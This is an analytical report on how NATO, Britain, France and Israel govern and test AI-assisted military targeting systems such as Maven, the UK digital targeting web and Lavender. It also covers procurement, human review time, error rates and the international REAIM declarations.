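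By November 2026 everyone in Allied Command Operations could use Maven, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who leads the rollout, said that generals and admirals support it and that the resistance comes from the "frozen middle", officers of his own rank who prefer PowerPoint. He called that thinking dangerous. Some of the resistance is probably habit. But sceptical soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off Maven algorithms when accuracy fell, so it would be worth finding out why these officers hold back before trying to change their minds.

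NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in 2021, set out six principles that should govern these systems: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. They are political commitments, and each government judges its own compliance. Hegseth's declaration that the days of "equitable AI" were over is hard to reconcile with the commitment to mitigate bias, but the other members have no means of making the United States comply.

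Each NATO member keeps the final say over its own forces and can refuse to let its aircraft attack a target that NATO staff have chosen. How much protection this gives depends on what the national representative can see, because someone who checks the target on the same Maven map will miss the same errors.

NATO also has no parliament that could demand test results. National parliaments can question their own governments, but each government is one of the system's 32 joint owners.

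### Britain's digital targeting web

Britain is building a digital targeting web, a broader system than Maven that will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, describes it as a decision-support system made of many connected parts. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, and the system alerts the commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to confirm it. The system matches the tank to a weapon only after that. If real users work this way, a second sensor will check the first, giving a reviewer separate evidence that a single feed can't provide.

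The government promised a minimum version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. It announced £1 billion for the project in 2025. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, puts the latest allocation at £1.8 billion. The timetable looks optimistic because the web depends on a separate programme for shared data and networks, which POST says is behind schedule. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, also criticises "a dearth of outcome metrics", so the ministry could declare the web delivered without showing that it improved targeting.

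Parts of the digital targeting web already exist. The Army took a prototype of its contribution, Project Asgard, to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The government's defence laboratory, Dstl, has tried out prototypes for the web in exercises, some with international partners, according to its *Building the Digital Targeting Web*. Dstl also helps develop the underlying technology, so its staff know enough to find faults early, but they are also partly testing their own work.

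Palantir will supply some of the rest. In September 2025 the UK government announced a partnership with the company that it said could be worth up to £750 million over five years. The government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* describes some of the resulting tools as giving commanders "faster options for attacking an enemy target". On 30 December the ministry signed a three-year agreement with Palantir for £240.6 million. TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* explains that the ministry used a defence and security exemption to avoid a competition. The price is public, and anyone can ask for a redacted copy of the contract.

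Palantir also helped to shape the rules for buying software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom of information requests to show that the company led a private review of the ministry's software purchasing at about the time it won this contract. The review recommended less paperwork, lighter checks on new purchases, and expanding existing contracts without inviting rival bids. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. Palantir stood to gain from much of this advice because it already holds contracts that the ministry could expand. Still, a large supplier knows where purchases get delayed, and simpler buying need not mean weaker testing.

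CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) criticizes recent reforms for making British purchasing faster without necessarily dealing with what is unusual about AI. Telling whether an AI system works as intended takes specialist judgement, which faster contracting doesn't provide.

### Whether Britain applies its rules for dependable AI

The main British rulebook is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires defence organizations to follow five principles, which AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a law firm's summary, says organizations must continuously monitor an AI system's performance and include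 AI-specific risks in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppliers must provide evidence about their products, including where the data came from.

The best evidence on whether anyone follows these rules is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Seventeen defence organizations, from the Army to the nuclear weapons establishment, had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers write an annual statement, with auditable evidence, on how their organization applies the rules. The ministry concluded from the first statements that its work was "at a formative stage". Over half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the organizations named a shortage of qualified and experienced staff as their main problem.

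The senior officers make sure that somebody has a process for testing and certifying systems, but they do neither themselves. The ministry leaves most risks to local managers, though it says that novel, contentious or higher-risk uses may need approval at a very senior level, sometimes from a minister. This gives Britain a clear way to stop a dangerous project, provided the local manager recognizes the danger and reports it to superiors.

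The ministry also wrote that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but offered little to support this. The statements are self-assessments, and the ministry's summary of them does not give the number of systems, tests or failures. GAO's survey of ten American organizations also relied on their own answers, but GAO, an outside auditor, chose the questions and reported publicly that four of the ten had not identified the operational risks. The British report does not contain enough information to produce a similar figure. The ministry's admission of a staff shortage is still useful, since it has little reason to invent one.

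Frequent updates to AI systems are a problem for both British and American rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls Britain's 2024 guidance, which proposes AI audits and certified operators, a promising start. But the paper finds that neither this guidance nor the American directive on autonomous weapons specifies how its principles apply to systems that keep changing.

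Outsiders have had to piece together even a list of what these rules cover. Drone Wars UK published one in *Killing By Code* and believes it was the first.

### Safeguards that must "accelerate tempo"

The team building the targeting web has adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". In the RUSI study *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) criticise this as a misunderstanding of what safeguards are. UK Defence Journal reports that they argue every check adds a step to the targeting cycle, even if the check is automated. Some practitioners they interviewed doubted the need for rigorous legal and ethical safeguards because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them.

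The RUSI researchers are right about any single strike, but early checks can save time over a whole campaign. If staff verify a list of fixed sites in peacetime, reviewers have less to look up when the war starts. The Minab strike shows what can happen when staff haven't done this. The researchers may have meant that early checks can save time, but their wording implies that a check has failed if it slows things down. Hegseth treats testing in much the same way in his list of "blockers".

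One European general told the researchers about wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day. At that rate, twenty reviewers working around the clock would have just under ten minutes for each target, and a single commander reviewing them all would have 29 seconds.

Britain's rules on who approves a strike were made for slower wars. A targeting directive sets out who can take which decision, and ministers and senior officials decide on the most sensitive targets themselves. In counter-terrorism campaigns, they were often involved in individual operations planned over weeks. Tollast and colleagues think that in a large war most decisions will have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders, and that ministers must get used to answering for strikes they did not control. One official told them that damage from a strike now appears on social media at once, which makes ministers less willing to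 delegate these decisions.

Delegating more strike approvals would remove some of the people who can stop a strike, but it might not remove much careful checking, since a minister shown hundreds of targets a day would have little to add. The more important choice is what junior commanders may approve without a second source of evidence, and a directive can set that limit before a war.

POST describes British policy on human control as "meaningful human control", while the ministry's 2025 report uses the looser phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry's phrase has the same weakness as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", because neither sets a minimum amount of time or evidence.

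### France's slower, national route

France chose to build its own platform for its armed forces instead of buying Palantir's. Work on Artemis, a system for combining and analysing military data, began in 2017, and a joint venture between the French companies Thales and Atos won the contract to complete and deploy it in 2022. By comparison, NATO took about six months to buy Maven, which was a finished product. In 2024 France also created an agency, AMIAD, to develop AI systems inside the defence ministry. The ministry has since signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French maker of language models.

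France's procurement directorate, the DGA, buys equipment and runs its own test centres. Technical units in the army, navy and air force then try the equipment out with military users. France therefore has many skilled testers inside government, but the organization that chose a product also judges whether it meets its specification, which the American system was meant to avoid. France mainly gains control from this arrangement. It can inspect software that French companies write for it, and a French headquarters does not have to change its models when Washington drops a supplier.

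### Israel's target databases

Israel, a close partner that has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, has used AI to generate targets on a larger scale than any other ally. According to Tollast and colleagues, its systems "bank" targets before a conflict in databases that track and update thousands of them. The military has spoken publicly about one system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day.

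Far less is certain about Lavender, which reportedly rated how likely individuals were to be militants. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war in Gaza. The army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

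If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were marked wrongly. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. The estimate also depends on a hand check of only 300 people. With a sample that size, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%, and the checkers may have relied on the same intelligence as the software. Still, on this account someone measured an error rate before deployment. Testing alone does not protect people if senior officers accept a 10% error rate, as the account says they did.

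The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence on named people, but they conflict over whether analysts then examined each person or relied on the list alone.

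Public evidence cannot settle how carefully Israeli personnel reviewed the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong, and the study of 2,015 Israeli personnel found no sign that they deferred to the machine. But they were working on a replica, without the pressure of the first weeks of a war. The anonymous officers described that pressure first-hand, but outsiders cannot check their accounts. Logs of how long each review took could resolve the question, but the military has not released them.

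In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The decision did not directly concern a targeting tool, and a customer can move its data elsewhere. But it shows that a supplier may act where no public regulator does, and that it may depend on the press to learn what its customer is doing.

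### How American speed spreads, and whether tests travel with it

Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models binds only his own department, but it can affect allies through shared software. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* notice says that the British software is interoperable with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. If the Americans move to a new version while an ally waits to test it, some functions may temporarily stop working together. Americans also hold influential posts in the alliance. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, has made "digital lethality" a priority, and an American colonel runs the Maven rollout.

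POST warns that dependence on foreign technology companies can undermine national autonomy and create a security risk. The White House has a similar fear about American suppliers. A European government that uses Maven has to worry about both the supplier and the supplier's government.

Connected systems do have safety benefits. Tollast and colleagues warn that one ally may know that a strike would endanger civilians while another's unconnected system marks the same place as a legitimate target. Sharing the first ally's information would prevent that mistake. But if the allies share one database, an outdated entry will mislead all of them, and none will have a separate system to check it against. The safest arrangement is probably for allies to exchange warnings about protected sites while keeping some of their own sources.

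Shared software could also save allies from repeating each other's tests. Under the British rules, an organization could include American test results in the evidence for its annual statement, though it would still have to make the statement itself. The results may be hard to get because much of what Maven does is classified.

Even a complete set of American results would not transfer directly. Take the launcher detector from the earlier example, which finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of empty tiles. With 100 launchers in 100,000 tiles, 8.7% of its alerts were correct. Suppose that an ally watches a region with only 10 launchers in the same number of tiles. The model will then raise about 9.5 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so its precision falls to

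9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The model has not changed, but more than 99% of its alerts are now false. If the two regions look alike, the ally can calculate the precision from the American figures for missed launchers and false alarms. If they differ in terrain or weather, the ally needs new images. Results for language models are even harder to reuse. The Americans replaced the model in their own Maven during 2026, so an ally can learn little about the current version from earlier tests.

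Allied militaries also need to repeat tests with users, because a small headquarters with three analysts on a night shift will not catch as many false alarms as an American one with twenty, however good the original trial was.

### International declarations

Governments have tried to agree on common standards at three summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the results. The table adds later figures for 2026 to that comparison.

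| Summit | Document | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

None of the three is legally binding. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between the United States and Europe made some of the 85 countries at A Coruña hesitate to sign. The final list of signatories, in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), fits that explanation fairly well. It includes Britain, France and 22 other NATO members, but not the United States or Israel. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, are also missing,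 although Finland and Norway signed and they border Russia too.

The text contains 20 principles. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, they include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing and training for operators. RSIS notes that the text omits three of an expert commission's five main recommendations, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The organizers, the Netherlands and South Korea, have also taken the issue to the United Nations, where the General Assembly passed resolutions in 2024 and 2025 and called for three days of talks in Geneva.

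The American refusal matters more for its effect on information sharing than for its legal effect. Washington's own 2023 political declaration, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed, already calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life. The A Coruña text also encourages sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Allies that run an American platform would gain the most from such an exchange with the United States, but the national security exception is wide enough that Washington could have signed and still withheld its test results.
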